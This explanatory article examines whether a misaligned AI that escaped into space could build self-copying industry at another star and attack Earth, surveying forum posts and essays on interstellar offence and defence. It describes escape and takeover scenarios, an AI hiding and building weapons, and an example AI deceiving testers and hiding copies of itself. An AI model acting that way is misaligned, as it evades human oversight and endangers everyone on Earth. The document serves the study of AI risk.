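# Could an escaped rogue AI strike back at Earth from another star?

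## The scenario and its distances

An escaped AI is a hypothetical misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers never intended, that has left Earth and can build industry without human help. A few writers on AI risk and the far future have asked whether such a system, once settled around another star, could attack Earth from there or spread back to the Sun. Their work consists mostly of essays and forum posts, but much of the engineering they draw on is older. Since the 1960s, astronomers and engineers have studied how machines might settle the galaxy, often to ask why no alien machines seem to have done so already, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

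The scenario has four stages. First, an AI gets a spacecraft out of the solar system. Second, the craft crosses to another star and brakes there. Third, the AI mines asteroids or planets, builds power plants and factories, and copies itself. Fourth, it could use this growing industry to attack Earth by firing an object at close to the speed of light, aiming a beam, or sending its own probes back. Such a relativistic projectile, which many writers call a relativistic kill vehicle (RKV), destroys by its motion alone. Before the third stage, the AI is only a few grams to many tonnes of machinery, years of travel from anything it could harm.

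As of December 2026, no AI can do any of this. The scenario needs a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, called such craft hypothetical, and the astronomer Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, still reports only a forecast that they will be built. NASA's Voyager 1, the most distant human-made object, did not reach one light-day from Earth, the distance light travels in 24 hours, until 18 November 2026 (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*).

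### Distances, speeds and the age of news

Astronomers measure distances within the solar system in astronomical units. One unit is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, which light crosses in eight minutes and 20 seconds. Distances between stars are usually given in light-years. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, 9.46 trillion kilometres or some 63,000 astronomical units. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the distance to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, as 4.24 light-years and the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft as about 61,000 kilometres an hour. At that speed the trip to Proxima would take roughly 75,000 years.

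So the scenario assumes much faster craft, with speeds given as fractions of the speed of light, c. The symbol β stands for that fraction, so a craft with β = 0.5 moves at 0.5c, or half the speed of light. The factor γ, equal to 1/√(1−β²), measures how strongly relativity affects the craft. It is 1.005 at 0.1c, 1.15 at 0.5c, 2.29 at 0.9c and 7.09 at 0.99c. Clocks on board run slow by the factor γ, so a crossing to Proxima at 0.9c takes 4.7 years by Earth's calendar and about two years by the ship's. Kinetic energy is proportional to γ − 1, so it rises steeply near the speed of light. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c raises the speed by 10% and multiplies the energy by 4.7.

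The table gives crossing times in years, by Earth's calendar, for a craft that cruises the whole way.

| Journey | Distance in light-years | At 0.1c | At 0.5c | At 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 | 42 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| HD 40307, an orange dwarf star | 42 | 420 | 84 | 47 |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 | 1 million | 200,000 | 110,000 |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million | 25 million | 5 million | 2.8 million |

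The distance column also gives the light delay to each place. Light takes three to 22 minutes to reach Earth from Mars and 4.24 years from Proxima. No signal travels faster than light, so any news from these places is at least that old. Suppose an AI at Proxima doubled its industry every year. Even through a perfect telescope, astronomers on Earth would see that industry at about one-nineteenth of its current size.

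The delay also puts anyone attacking Earth at a disadvantage. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to a video on interstellar war, describes an invented civilisation at HD 40307 whose invasion fleet travels at 0.25c. The trip takes 168 years, and the fleet sets out with observations already 42 years old. A fleet that arrived in 2023 would have left in 1855 and prepared for the Earth of 1813. In general, if an attacker cannot update its plans in flight, the age of its information on arrival is the light delay multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β is its speed as a fraction of c. For Proxima, that is nine years at 0.9c and 47 years at 0.1c. The example slightly overstates Earth's advantage over an escaped AI, which would leave with detailed knowledge of Earth, whereas aliens would have to learn about humanity from scratch.

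### A probe as the seed of an industry

Nobody could ship a whole economy to another star, but the scenario requires only a payload that can land on an asteroid or moon, dig up raw material, generate power, and turn the material into more of its own machinery. Borgue and Hein list nearly the same functions for a self-replicating probe, which appeals to them because its numbers could grow exponentially. Their near-term design copies only about 70 percent of its mass and carries its microchips and other electronics from Earth. Such a craft could multiply for a while, but every copy would use up some of the electronics, and growth would stop when they ran out. Only a probe that can make all its own parts, including chips, is a seed in the full sense.

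*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-replicating probe as a collection of different machines that can replicate only as a group, rather than a single device that copies itself like a bacterium. It draws on a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas for a probe that weighs around 10 million tonnes with its fuel and whose factory builds one new probe every 500 years. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg take the 500-tonne replicating part of Freitas's design as an upper limit on the seed's mass, but use 30 grams as their working figure. They note that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and that an acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns.

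Those two masses differ by a factor of 17 million, and the lower one rests on the general assumption that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does. That is reasonable as a claim about what physics allows, but much weaker as a forecast, because an acorn grows in soil, air and water, and the probe would have to grow on bare rock in a vacuum, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge.

Replication also needs some kind of mind. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that the main difficulty for the AI on such a probe is adapting the design to whatever the new system contains, because asteroids, comets and moons may differ widely in composition and in how easily a machine can mine them. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, wants the AI to be capable enough to run the probe but constrained enough to do no harm,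 and suggests capping the number of generations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous and defends a bounded kind. The escape scenario assumes a capable AI without such constraints, so any limit on copying would be one the AI set for itself.

Fixed installations at home can launch a probe, but nothing at the destination can catch it, so Armstrong and Sandberg have it brake with its own rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the ratio of the craft's mass before braking to its mass afterward as exp(artanh β / w), where β is its initial speed and w is the effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of c. For their fusion rocket, w is 0.084. Stopping a 30-gram payload then takes a craft of about 100 grams from 0.1c, 20 kilograms from 0.5c, 13.6 tonnes from 0.8c, and 1.3 billion tonnes from 0.99c. A relativistic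 projectile needs no braking fuel because it never stops, so weapons will tend to travel faster than settlers.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilisation that uses the Sun's power to launch craft from home. An escaped AI would have no such launcher unless it had already built industry inside the solar system, so it would have to carry fuel for speeding up as well as slowing down. This squares the mass ratio (fuelled mass divided by empty mass). With the same fusion rocket, a 30-gram payload needs a craft of about 320 grams to travel at 0.1c and almost 14 tonnes to travel at 0.5c. A 500-tonne payload needs about 5,400 tonnes and 230 million tonnes respectively. An escaped AI carrying heavy machinery would therefore probably travel slowly, taking four decades or more to reach the nearest star.

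### The power of a star

The most important thing the AI would find on arrival is energy. The Sun radiates 3.83 × 10^26 watts, according to NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*. That is about 20 trillion times humanity's average rate of energy use in 2025, which *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives as 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The usual proposal for collecting a star's energy is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the star. Kurzgesagt treats one percent of the star's light as a plausible amount to collect, which would be 3.8 × 10^24 watts around the Sun. Proxima gives off less than a fifth of one percent as much light as the Sun, but one percent of its light would still be some 300 million times what humanity uses.

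Astronomers rank civilisations by the power they use, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Kardashev II civilisation uses the whole power of one star, and a Kardashev III civilisation that of a galaxy. Gurses uses a continuous version, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10 with P in watts, which puts II at 10^26 watts, III at 10^36 and present-day humanity at 0.73. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) recounts that Kardashev assumed energy use would grow one percent a year and so expected humanity to need about 3,200 years to reach II. The paper casts doubt on continued exponential growth and raises the possibility that humanity can't reach II.

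Self-copying industry could grow much faster than one percent a year, if it works. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury and assumes that five years pass between digging up material and getting power from the collectors made from it. After that delay, each generation of collectors powers the construction of a larger one. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about nine kilowatts per square metre, and Armstrong's collectors convert a third of it, so the first square kilometre yields about three gigawatts. Getting from there to one percent of the Sun's output takes about 50 doublings. That is 50 years if each doubling takes a year, 500 years if each takes a decade, and 25,000 years if each takes the 500 years that Freitas's factory needs to make one probe. The date of the earliest possible attack depends on the doubling time,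 which nobody has measured because no such industry has existed.

### Lost territory or lasting danger

Writers count the harm from an escape in two quite different ways.

In one scenario, an escaped AI remains a lasting danger to everyone on Earth. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes friendly AIs that guard Earth but stay there, while a hostile one escapes, gathers resources in space and builds a weapon too large for any defence on Earth to stop, such as a laser with a beam wider than the planet. The post does not specify whether this happens in the asteroid belt or around another star, which matters a good deal. Distance may also offer no protection from misaligned AI. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this risk is almost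 completely correlated across planets, so if misaligned AI strikes one, it will probably strike them all. The harm here is measured as the yearly chance that people on Earth die.

On the other view, the AI takes stars that humanity might have settled and has little to gain by coming back. The closest thing to a worked-out argument for this is about galaxies. In *War in space*, Wiblin concludes from known physics that war between galaxies strongly favours the defender, meaning that a successful attack takes far more resources than defence. Wiblin argues that whoever settles a galaxy first will therefore probably keep it. If the same holds between stars, an escaped AI would permanently close off the stars it took but leave Earth alone.

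How bad that is depends on whether one counts future lives. It might do no harm to people alive today, but the loss of future lives could be enormous. Ellery cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that assumes ten billion people per star. On that figure, each star the AI takes first could have supported more people than live on Earth now.

The two counts are compatible, since an AI could both take the stars and threaten Earth. They differ on a few questions that calculation can partly settle: how much energy it would take to wreck a planet from light-years away, how soon a young colony could produce that much, whether Earth would see the attack coming in time to respond, and whether the AI would have a reason to attack when doing so might reveal its location. Separately, an AI with no wish to harm anyone might still keep sending out probes until the growing region they settle,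 called the expansion wave, reached the Sun. Distance affects every answer, since a colony at Proxima sees Earth as it was four years ago and one in Andromeda sees it as it was before there were any humans.

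## The case that an escaped AI remains a danger to Earth

The most direct argument for lasting danger comes from *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose writer labelled it a quick draft after a few hours' thought. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and it treats an AI as friendly if it does what the people in charge of it want. The argument has four premises:

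1. Several superintelligent AIs exist at once, some friendly and some hostile.
2. The friendly ones answer to people who do not settle space on any serious scale.
3. A hostile one escapes into space.
4. It can gather enough resources there to build a decisively large weapon.

If all four premises hold, the friendly AIs can neither stop the attack nor help anyone recover from it, and humanity may die out. This conclusion follows from the premises, and the last premise nearly contains it, since a decisive weapon is by definition one that the defenders cannot beat. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the premises are supported.

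### Why the friendly AIs might stay at home

The premise that several AIs exist at once rules out a pivotal act, in which the first friendly superintelligence does something drastic so that nobody can ever build a hostile one. Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, gives the usual example of melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI), and says the leading labs no longer seemed to discuss such acts. Without a pivotal act, people would have to regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build a dangerous one, or rely on friendly AIs to hold off hostile ones indefinitely.

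A commenter on Barten's post thought friendly AIs could guard against hostile ones by expanding into space first. Once they had claimed the free resources there, a hostile AI built later could not match their resources, even if it caught up in technology. Barten replied that a friendly AI has to respect what people want. Most people, he argued, would fear a power in space greater than their own, whatever experts told them, and would try to rein it in. The commenter answered that fear also gives countries a reason to expand, because the first to do so might be able to disarm its rivals. Every option would look frightening unless governments could agree to hold back and trust the agreement.

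Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, add a legal reason. A friendly AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can take resources on Earth or beyond it without permission. A police AI, for example, can act only on its own state's territory and only after a crime. This handicap matters most before the escape, because no state owns the space around Proxima and an army's AI could attack a hostile machine there without invading anyone's territory. Otto and SammyDMartin also grant that lawful AIs would have money, labour and official help that an outlaw lacks, and they conclude that the balance is uncertain.

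People are already planning to put AI in orbit. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that Starmind, a planned SpaceX system of a million satellites in low Earth orbit, has been approved, to the dismay of the European Southern Observatory, whose astronomers would have to look past the satellites. Companies evidently will go to space when they see a use for it, though they meet resistance. But the friendly side would need an industry that mines asteroids and copies itself, and satellites launched from the ground are far short of that.

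The post gives no reason to expect that a hostile AI would escape. In an example by Otto and SammyDMartin, a fictional AI called LogiCore-7 deceives its testers and hides copies of itself in connected systems, but security monitors notice the odd traffic and people isolate its servers in time. Layers of imperfect defence can stop an AI this way, but they fail if the attacker needs to win in only one area, a condition that Otto and SammyDMartin call the single domain theorem. Space could be such an area, because one successful launch might be enough.

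### The minimum viable defence

The LessWrong post draws a general rule, the "minimum viable defense theorem", from its four premises. The rule applies wherever someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage by mobilising resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines such an advantage as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The theorem holds that defenders must mobilise at least enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the resources they leave unused.

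The post gives no figures, but a simple model shows what share of resources the defenders would need. Let T be all the resources within reach and D the part the defenders hold, so that a hostile AI can use the remaining T − D. Suppose a successful attack takes r times the resources of the defence it has to overcome. The defenders are safe if T − D is no more than rD, which means their share, D/T, must be at least 1/(1 + r). They need half of everything if attack and defence take equal resources, about 1 percent if an attack takes 100 times as much as the defence, and about 99 percent if it takes a hundredth as much.

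Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a friendly AI that stays on Earth and runs on sunlight is safe from an enemy free to use the rest only if r is above 2.2 billion. Nuclear fuel would add to its supply, up to the point where the waste heat made the planet unlivable. The post's argument is strongest here, and it holds even if defending takes a millionth of the energy that attacking does. If the defenders hold the Sun and the AI holds N stars like it, r must be at least N for the defenders to be safe, although an AI spread across light-years would struggle to aim all its parts at one target on time. Wiblin's case that war between galaxies favours the defender amounts to a claim that r is very large.

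The theorem also has a version about knowledge. If new science can yield a decisive weapon, the defenders must discover and weaponise enough of it to beat any weapon made from the science they have not discovered. Nobody could check whether a defender had met that standard, because it refers to weapons nobody has thought of. The commenter on Barten's post gave a partial answer, arguing that if a discovery did let a small actor destroy a much larger civilisation, the larger one would probably find it first and could then enforce a ban. But the enforcers could not reach an AI several light-years away.

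The post recommends supporting a pause in AI development, performing a pivotal act if superintelligence can be aligned, or ensuring that friendly AIs answer to people who intend to occupy enough of space and of weaponisable science. A pause is meant to prevent the contest that the plan to occupy space is meant to win. Settling space might also help humanity survive an attack on Earth, unless Ord is right that misaligned AI would reach every planet, a claim that *Space settlement and the time of perils* doubts.

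### Shooting first at an unfinished weapon

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that large structures in space are fragile. Tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite, and a thin, very wide device for focusing a giant laser should be even easier to break. An AI on Earth might destroy it with a projectile that took far fewer resources to make than the laser. The commenter therefore expected Earth to have the advantage at first but lose it later, because a Dyson swarm could produce vastly more energy than Earth can. The reply was that this is probably true but doesn't defeat the argument, since the escaped AI could gather its resources further out.

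The extra distance to another star could protect an AI by delaying both Earth's view of it and any attack. An AI at Proxima that doubles its industry every year is already about 19 times bigger than it looks from Earth, and a projectile sent at 0.9c needs another 4.7 years to get there. By then, the industry is roughly 500 times the size Earth saw when it fired, so a shot meant to destroy the whole colony would destroy only a small part of it. If the doubling time were ten years, the colony would not even have doubled, and the shot might well destroy it. An AI in the asteroid belt would have almost no such protection, because its light takes less than an hour to reach Earth.

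Going further out has a price, however, since the AI's own weapons have to cross the same gap.

### Why a first strike looks better in space

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, concerns rival interstellar powers rather than AI, but it gives the fullest argument that attackers have the advantage in space. It starts with the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Gwern finds four features of nuclear war that made this tempting. An attacker could strike from many places at once, each strike was devastating, nothing could stop it, and the victim would see it coming too late to act. By contrast, conventional armies take weeks to assemble, often in plain view, and a country can lose ground and still regroup.

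Gwern thinks that all four features are stronger in space. Attackers can come from any direction, and defenders have no mountain passes to guard. A large enough rock, or a lighter projectile moving at a high enough fraction of light speed, does far more damage than a warhead. Blowing it up does not remove the danger, because the fragments of a billion tons of ice moving at half the speed of light still add up to a billion tons. If the object travels close to the speed of light, the news of its launch arrives only shortly before it does.

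Shattering the ice does leave its energy unchanged, but the pieces drift apart, so many would miss Earth if the defenders broke it up far enough away. How short the warning is depends on the projectile's speed. One launched from Proxima at 0.1c would arrive 38 years after the light from its launch. Gwern also admits that the extreme power needed rules out any design known to be feasible today.

Gwern concedes much more to the defence. Attacking ships have nowhere to hide, so telescopes can find them from far away and lasers can hit them. People on a planet can shelter under hundreds of metres of rock and use the oceans to absorb the heat of enemy lasers, while a ship can carry little armour and has trouble shedding heat. Any breakthrough that makes attacking ships practical may help the defenders more, since they do not have to carry their equipment across space. Gwern accepts that a network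 of telescopes linked to one massive laser would beat any half-plausible fleet.

Gwern argues that a large asteroid is harder to stop because it shares some of the planet's advantages. The attacker could bury a laser in it, cool the laser with the surrounding rock, and shoot down whatever the defenders sent. The asteroid could lose every exchange and still succeed if it lasted until impact. Gwern writes that it is "not clear" whether this would be enough, but then assumes that it would. The essay's headline claim, that pre-emptive strikes are close to guaranteed, depends on this assumption, which determines how large r is. The argument about buried lasers also doesn't apply to a light relativistic projectile, which has no room for one and would have to rely on speed.

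The Cold War did not end in a first strike. Gwern admits that those who called for one look foolish in hindsight, and attributes the outcome to second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after an attack. Second strikes are also possible in space. A hidden fleet could listen for a constant signal from home and set off for revenge if it stopped. Or a civilisation could keep a stream of projectiles flying towards a rival, slightly off course, and correct their aim if the rival attacked.

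But a victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout identifies the country that made the bomb. An interstellar attacker could throw a comet from the victim's own outer solar system or a third party's, so the victim might never learn who did it or take revenge on the wrong star. This is Gwern's main reason for thinking that deterrence would fail in space.

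Most of this difficulty goes away if only one AI is known to have escaped, because Earth would have one suspect. It would return if several AIs had escaped, if human colonies had become rivals, or if nobody had noticed the escape. Even if Earth knew who had attacked, it might not know where to aim. An AI that had spread to dozens of stars could survive losing one, whereas nearly all of humanity would be on one planet whose position the AI knew exactly. This imbalance would weaken deterrence more than anonymity would.

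Gwern's logic applies to Earth as well. If striking first is the only safe course, humanity should attack as soon as it finds the colony, while the colony is still small. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide or attack first.

### Whoever grows first

A related argument concerns growth. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd worries that people could order an obedient AI to take over the world. The AI would hide, set up factories that copy themselves, make itself more intelligent, and design weapons until one worked. If the factories were not safe underground, it could build them as far from Earth as necessary. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off at peace. Whoever goes all out first probably wins. The argument applies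 even more strongly to a misaligned AI, because nobody has to give the order.

Herd also thinks that physics favours the attacker, because it is harder to stop an explosion than to set one off by surprise. In the comments, Herd argued that people can release a great deal of energy wherever they like but can hardly build anything that withstands a nuclear bomb. One commenter objected that defenders can grow exponentially too, so the balance need not shift. Herd replied that decent people would hesitate to turn the Moon into factories and ruthless ones would not, but admitted that the true balance is unknown. Another commenter pointed out that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same power for a pivotal act. Herd agreed, but expected such people to put it off.

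*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the value of a head start in building a Dyson swarm. In its model, the swarm's collecting area doubles roughly every eight months, growing about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If someone started with $500 million and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The builder might hide by posing as an asteroid-mining company or working on the far side of the Sun, but the post estimates only about a 20 percent chance that this would work, and then not for long. Sceptical commenters replied that everyone with the technology would already be racing, and that a research effort large enough to develop it would be impossible to conceal. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores how the leading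 country in AI could come to control more than 99 percent of world output, partly through resources in space and possibly without any aggression towards other countries.

If an AI leaves for another star, however, the friendly AI that stays behind gets the head start, because the escaped AI's industry cannot grow while its probe is in flight. Suppose both begin with equal seeds and can double their industry every eight months. If the probe travels to Proxima at 0.9c, the friendly AI gains seven doublings, more than a hundredfold, before the escaped AI can start. At 0.1c the trip takes 42 years. In 33 years the friendly AI could complete the 50 doublings that separate Armstrong's first square kilometre of collectors from one percent of the Sun's output. The escaped AI would then have to catch up using a far dimmer star.

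Under those assumptions, the escaped AI could pull ahead only if the friendly side stayed at home for most of the voyage, or if the AI had already built industry inside the solar system before it left. The argument therefore depends more on the premise that people will keep their own AIs out of space than on the size of the weapon.

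## The case that it takes other stars but leaves Earth alone

The opposite view is that attacking across such distances uses more resources than it gains, so an escaped AI would settle unclaimed stars and leave the rest alone. Wiblin's account of war between galaxies retells *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay that the AI researcher Beren Millidge posted on 22 November 2025. Millidge asks how worried people should be if aligned AIs had settled the Milky Way and rogue AIs were loose in other galaxies. He concludes that a prepared galaxy would have little to fear. As he points out, Earth is not a prepared galaxy, and the argument is harder to apply to it.

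### Two equal galaxies

Millidge imagines a defender in the Milky Way and an attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each is a Kardashev III civilisation run by mature AI. Each has invented everything useful that can be invented, and their stars, mass and energy are equal to within a factor of ten. Nobody can travel faster than light, build wormholes or go back in time. Millidge also leaves out diplomacy, alliances, spying and cyberattack, though he guesses that cyberwar would favour the defender because cryptography does.

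Millidge then compares the resources each side needs. The ratio r, from the minimum viable defence, is how many times more resources an attack takes than the defence it has to overcome. He gives no figure for r but argues, weapon by weapon, that it is well above one. He chooses Andromeda because such a near neighbour gives the attacker one of its best chances.

### Beams, projectiles and invasion ships

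In a beam attack, Dyson swarms would each power a bank of lasers. Because the space between galaxies is almost empty, Millidge expects nearly all the light to arrive. If every star in Andromeda contributed, the attackers could put about 10^35 watts on a patch a few hundred kilometres across. Tearing Earth apart against its own gravity takes some 10^32 joules, so at that power it would take about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge mistakenly gives ten microseconds, and Wiblin a few.) The victims would get no warning, since nothing travels faster than the beam. The lasers wouldn't look suspicious beforehand either, because a peaceful civilisation could use the same equipment to send power between stars.

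Beams can't be aimed with up-to-date information. Attackers in Andromeda would see their target by light that left it 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Suppose a space habitat changes its speed by ten metres a second, about as fast as a sprinter runs, just after that light leaves it. Ignoring gravity, it will be more than 10,000 astronomical units from its expected position when the beam arrives. To be sure of a hit, the attackers would have to light up a circle of that radius, and even the output of the whole galaxy, spread over that area, would be only about nine times as bright as sunlight on Earth. Stars and planets can't dodge this way, so beams remain deadly to them and to anything tied to them.

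Relativistic projectiles can correct their aim in flight because they carry sensors and small engines. Millidge pictures a medium-sized craft that heads for a broad region of the enemy galaxy, surveys it during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight, picks its targets and breaks up into a cloud of small warheads. A galaxy could build trillions of them. But attacking with projectiles takes far more energy than attacking with light, and their mass can't be recovered. Light from their launch also arrives before they do, about 280,000 years earlier if they fly from Andromeda at 0.9c. Defenders can make a projectile miss without destroying it, by using a laser to burn off some of its surface, which can blind it and push it slightly sideways. In empty space, even a near miss does no damage.

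This assumes that the defenders spot the attack. Attackers could keep projectiles very cold and send their waste heat away from the target. Defenders could watch from outposts far beyond the edge of the galaxy and scatter dust along the likely approaches, so that anything fast would light up on impact. Millidge thinks the defender probably has the advantage but says there is no guarantee.

Invasion ships are the weakest of the three because they have to stop. The fuel for braking adds enormously to their mass. Braking also makes surprise difficult, because a rocket slows down by firing its exhaust toward its destination, and Millidge expects a large fleet's burn to last thousands of years. Magnetic sails, which brake by dragging against the thin gas in space, would glow too. Any survivors would then have to build an industry from nothing in a place where the defender has had millions of years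 to take the valuable resources.

A serious attacker would use all three. In Millidge's account, it would map the enemy for millions of years, then time the beams and the first wave of projectiles to strike together, which means launching the projectiles long before firing the lasers. After that it would fire without seeing the results, because light from the first hits would take 2.5 million years to return. It would send small self-replicating probes to settle in the wreckage only after wearing down the defences. Probes that took hold could build their own lasers inside the galaxy, where targets would be hundreds or thousands of light-years away instead of millions. Wiblin calls such a foothold the attacker's ideal.

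### How a careful defender would live

Millidge's defender avoids fixed locations. It takes the hydrogen out of its stars, a process called starlifting, and distributes it among billions of habitats that burn it in fusion reactors and change their orbits at random every few thousand years. It treats anything it leaves around a star or the galaxy's central black hole as expendable. It keeps spare factories cold and dark on obscure orbits, and it builds more telescopes and laser stations than it needs, so that losing many would not blind it. Patrols hunt down any probe that slips through. The defender also keeps a second strike ready, although Millidge expects it to be weaker than the original attack, since an aggressor who expects retaliation has had millions of years to prepare.

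He writes that attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The arithmetic supports this. Vaporising a layer of rock one metre thick takes about 3 × 10^10 joules per square metre. An attacking galaxy with 10^35 watts available would have to fire for nearly seven billion years to do that across the whole disc of the Milky Way, which is 100,000 light-years wide.

A civilisation that relies on dispersal for defence has to stay dispersed all the time, because it can't detect a beam before the beam arrives. Starlifting wastes some energy compared with a Dyson swarm, and spreading out slows thought, since the parts of a large mind have to be close together to exchange signals quickly. One forum commenter argued that if the most efficient structures are too big to dodge, the output the defender gives up by not building them should count as resources spent on defence,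 which makes r smaller than it looks. The same commenter still put the chance that defence wins out at about 80 percent.

### Why conquest would not pay

Millidge concludes that war between mature galaxies would last millions or even billions of years, permanently damage both sides, and use up more resources than the attacker could recover from what remained of the defender's galaxy. He tests this on a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Although it cares nothing for its neighbours, it would make more paperclips by converting its own galaxy and staying there, because a war would use more energy than it gained. He allows for two exceptions. An attacker may hate the other side enough to accept a loss in order to hurt it, or the defender may be so young and inexperienced that a first strike could destroy it with few resources.

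Wiblin applied this to the far future, describing a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Dividing up the galaxies would take only a few million years, after which borders would hardly move. Wiblin also argues that even an attacker with a grievance could probably get what it wanted more easily by negotiation or trade, and that a war on this scale would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties. If Wiblin is right, any galaxy that humanity's successors have properly settled would also be safe from an escaped AI.

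On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed that distance helps the defender, because an attacker can send only a little matter for a given amount of energy and a fast craft can explode on hitting a grain of dust. But a star gives out energy for billions of years. Shulman imagined an attack that uses a thousand years of one star's output and wins another star for a billion years. The attacker would gain a million times the energy it used, so the attack would be worth trying even if its chance of success were only slightly better than one in a million. By this reasoning, the energy needed for an attack isn't enough to deter one, and the defender has to be almost impossible to beat.

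Shulman also described a way defenders could make a star less valuable to an attacker. If they could use up its energy quickly, for instance by feeding the star to a black hole and powering weapons with the energy released, the attacker would use a lot of resources and gain very little. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and Shulman declined to say whether stars and galaxies would be too strong to be worth attacking. Millidge's paperclip argument is stronger while there are still unclaimed stars, since settling an empty system takes fewer resources than fighting for an occupied one. It applies less well once the empty systems run out.

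### What readers objected to

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections to Wiblin's version. Some, such as the idea that wormholes would let an attacker send troops through a single captured bridgehead, amount to rejecting the assumption of known physics. Another forum reader questioned a similar claim by Armstrong's co-author Anders Sandberg, who thinks that distance protects a civilisation once it has spread out. The reader worried that a weapon moving at almost the speed of light would arrive before anyone could see it coming. Millidge accepts this for beams, which is why his defender relies on dispersal. For projectiles, the objection is stronger at short range, where defenders would struggle to get even a modest warning of the launch.

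One of Wiblin's readers raised a more serious objection, asking what would stop a civilisation with a billion years' head start from overwhelming the defences with projectiles or ships. Millidge has an answer when the two sides are equals. Each projectile takes the attacker far more resources than the defender needs to deflect it, so the attacker runs out first. This argument fails if the attacker has more than r times the defender's resources, and no clever use of orbits would fix that.

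The same reader pointed out that light sails, thin mirrors that laser light can push along, leave no exhaust plume to give a ship away. This matters only for the invasion ships, since a projectile never brakes. It weakens the case against those ships, because a sail that brakes on starlight or thin gas needs no fuel. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous and undated review of Millidge's essay, makes a similar point but adds that a braking ship would still be noticeable, because magnetic sails give off visible radiation and light sails reflect a bright beam. That is probably enough to reveal a fleet. A single 30-gram seed, the payload an escaped AI would be most likely to send, would reflect or radiate much less.

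The review lists nine objections, and several of them help the defender. The reviewer is right that mirrors thousands of kilometres wide could not focus a beam so tightly over 2.5 million light-years, although the replacement figure is roughly a thousand times too large for visible light. The reviewer also doubts that lasers scattered over a galaxy could fire in step, but their timetable could be set long in advance. Millidge suggests hiding behind black holes, and the reviewer rightly objects that a black hole's gravity bends light around it and concentrates some of it behind. Dispersed habitats would also give off as much heat as crowded ones, so an attacker could see them. But the attacker would see where a habitat was five million years before the beam lands, and so still couldn't hit it.

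According to the review, pushing a billion-kilogram projectile off course by 25 metres per second would take about 10^20 joules of laser energy. That is a lot by human standards, but only about a millionth of the energy the same projectile carries at 0.9c. The review concludes that defenders probably still have the advantage between galaxies, though for different reasons than the ones Millidge stresses.

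### Neighbouring stars and young civilisations

Millidge states three limits on the argument, and all of them matter more for an escaped AI than for Andromeda. One is that attack and defence are much more finely balanced between neighbouring solar systems, where the defender keeps only a small advantage.

The dodging habitat shows why. If the attacker is at a star 4.24 light-years away, its information about the habitat's position and motion will be about eight and a half years old when its light arrives. In that time, a change of ten metres a second moves the habitat only 2.7 million kilometres, seven times the distance to the Moon. Light from a single Sun-like star, spread over a circle of that radius, would be some 12,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. To reduce that to nine times sunlight, as in the Andromeda case, where the attacker had a whole galaxy, the habitat would have to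 change its speed by more than 360 metres per second, and do so again every few years. That is possible, but no longer trivial.

The patchwork also can't rule out an early war, because it forms only after the early wars are over. Besides the easy first strike on an inexperienced defender, Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, when rival settlers arrive at about the same time and fight over who will own it. An escaped AI and the people it escaped from would fit that description closely, since they would have set out from the same solar system, perhaps within decades of each other, and neither would yet hold more than a few stars.

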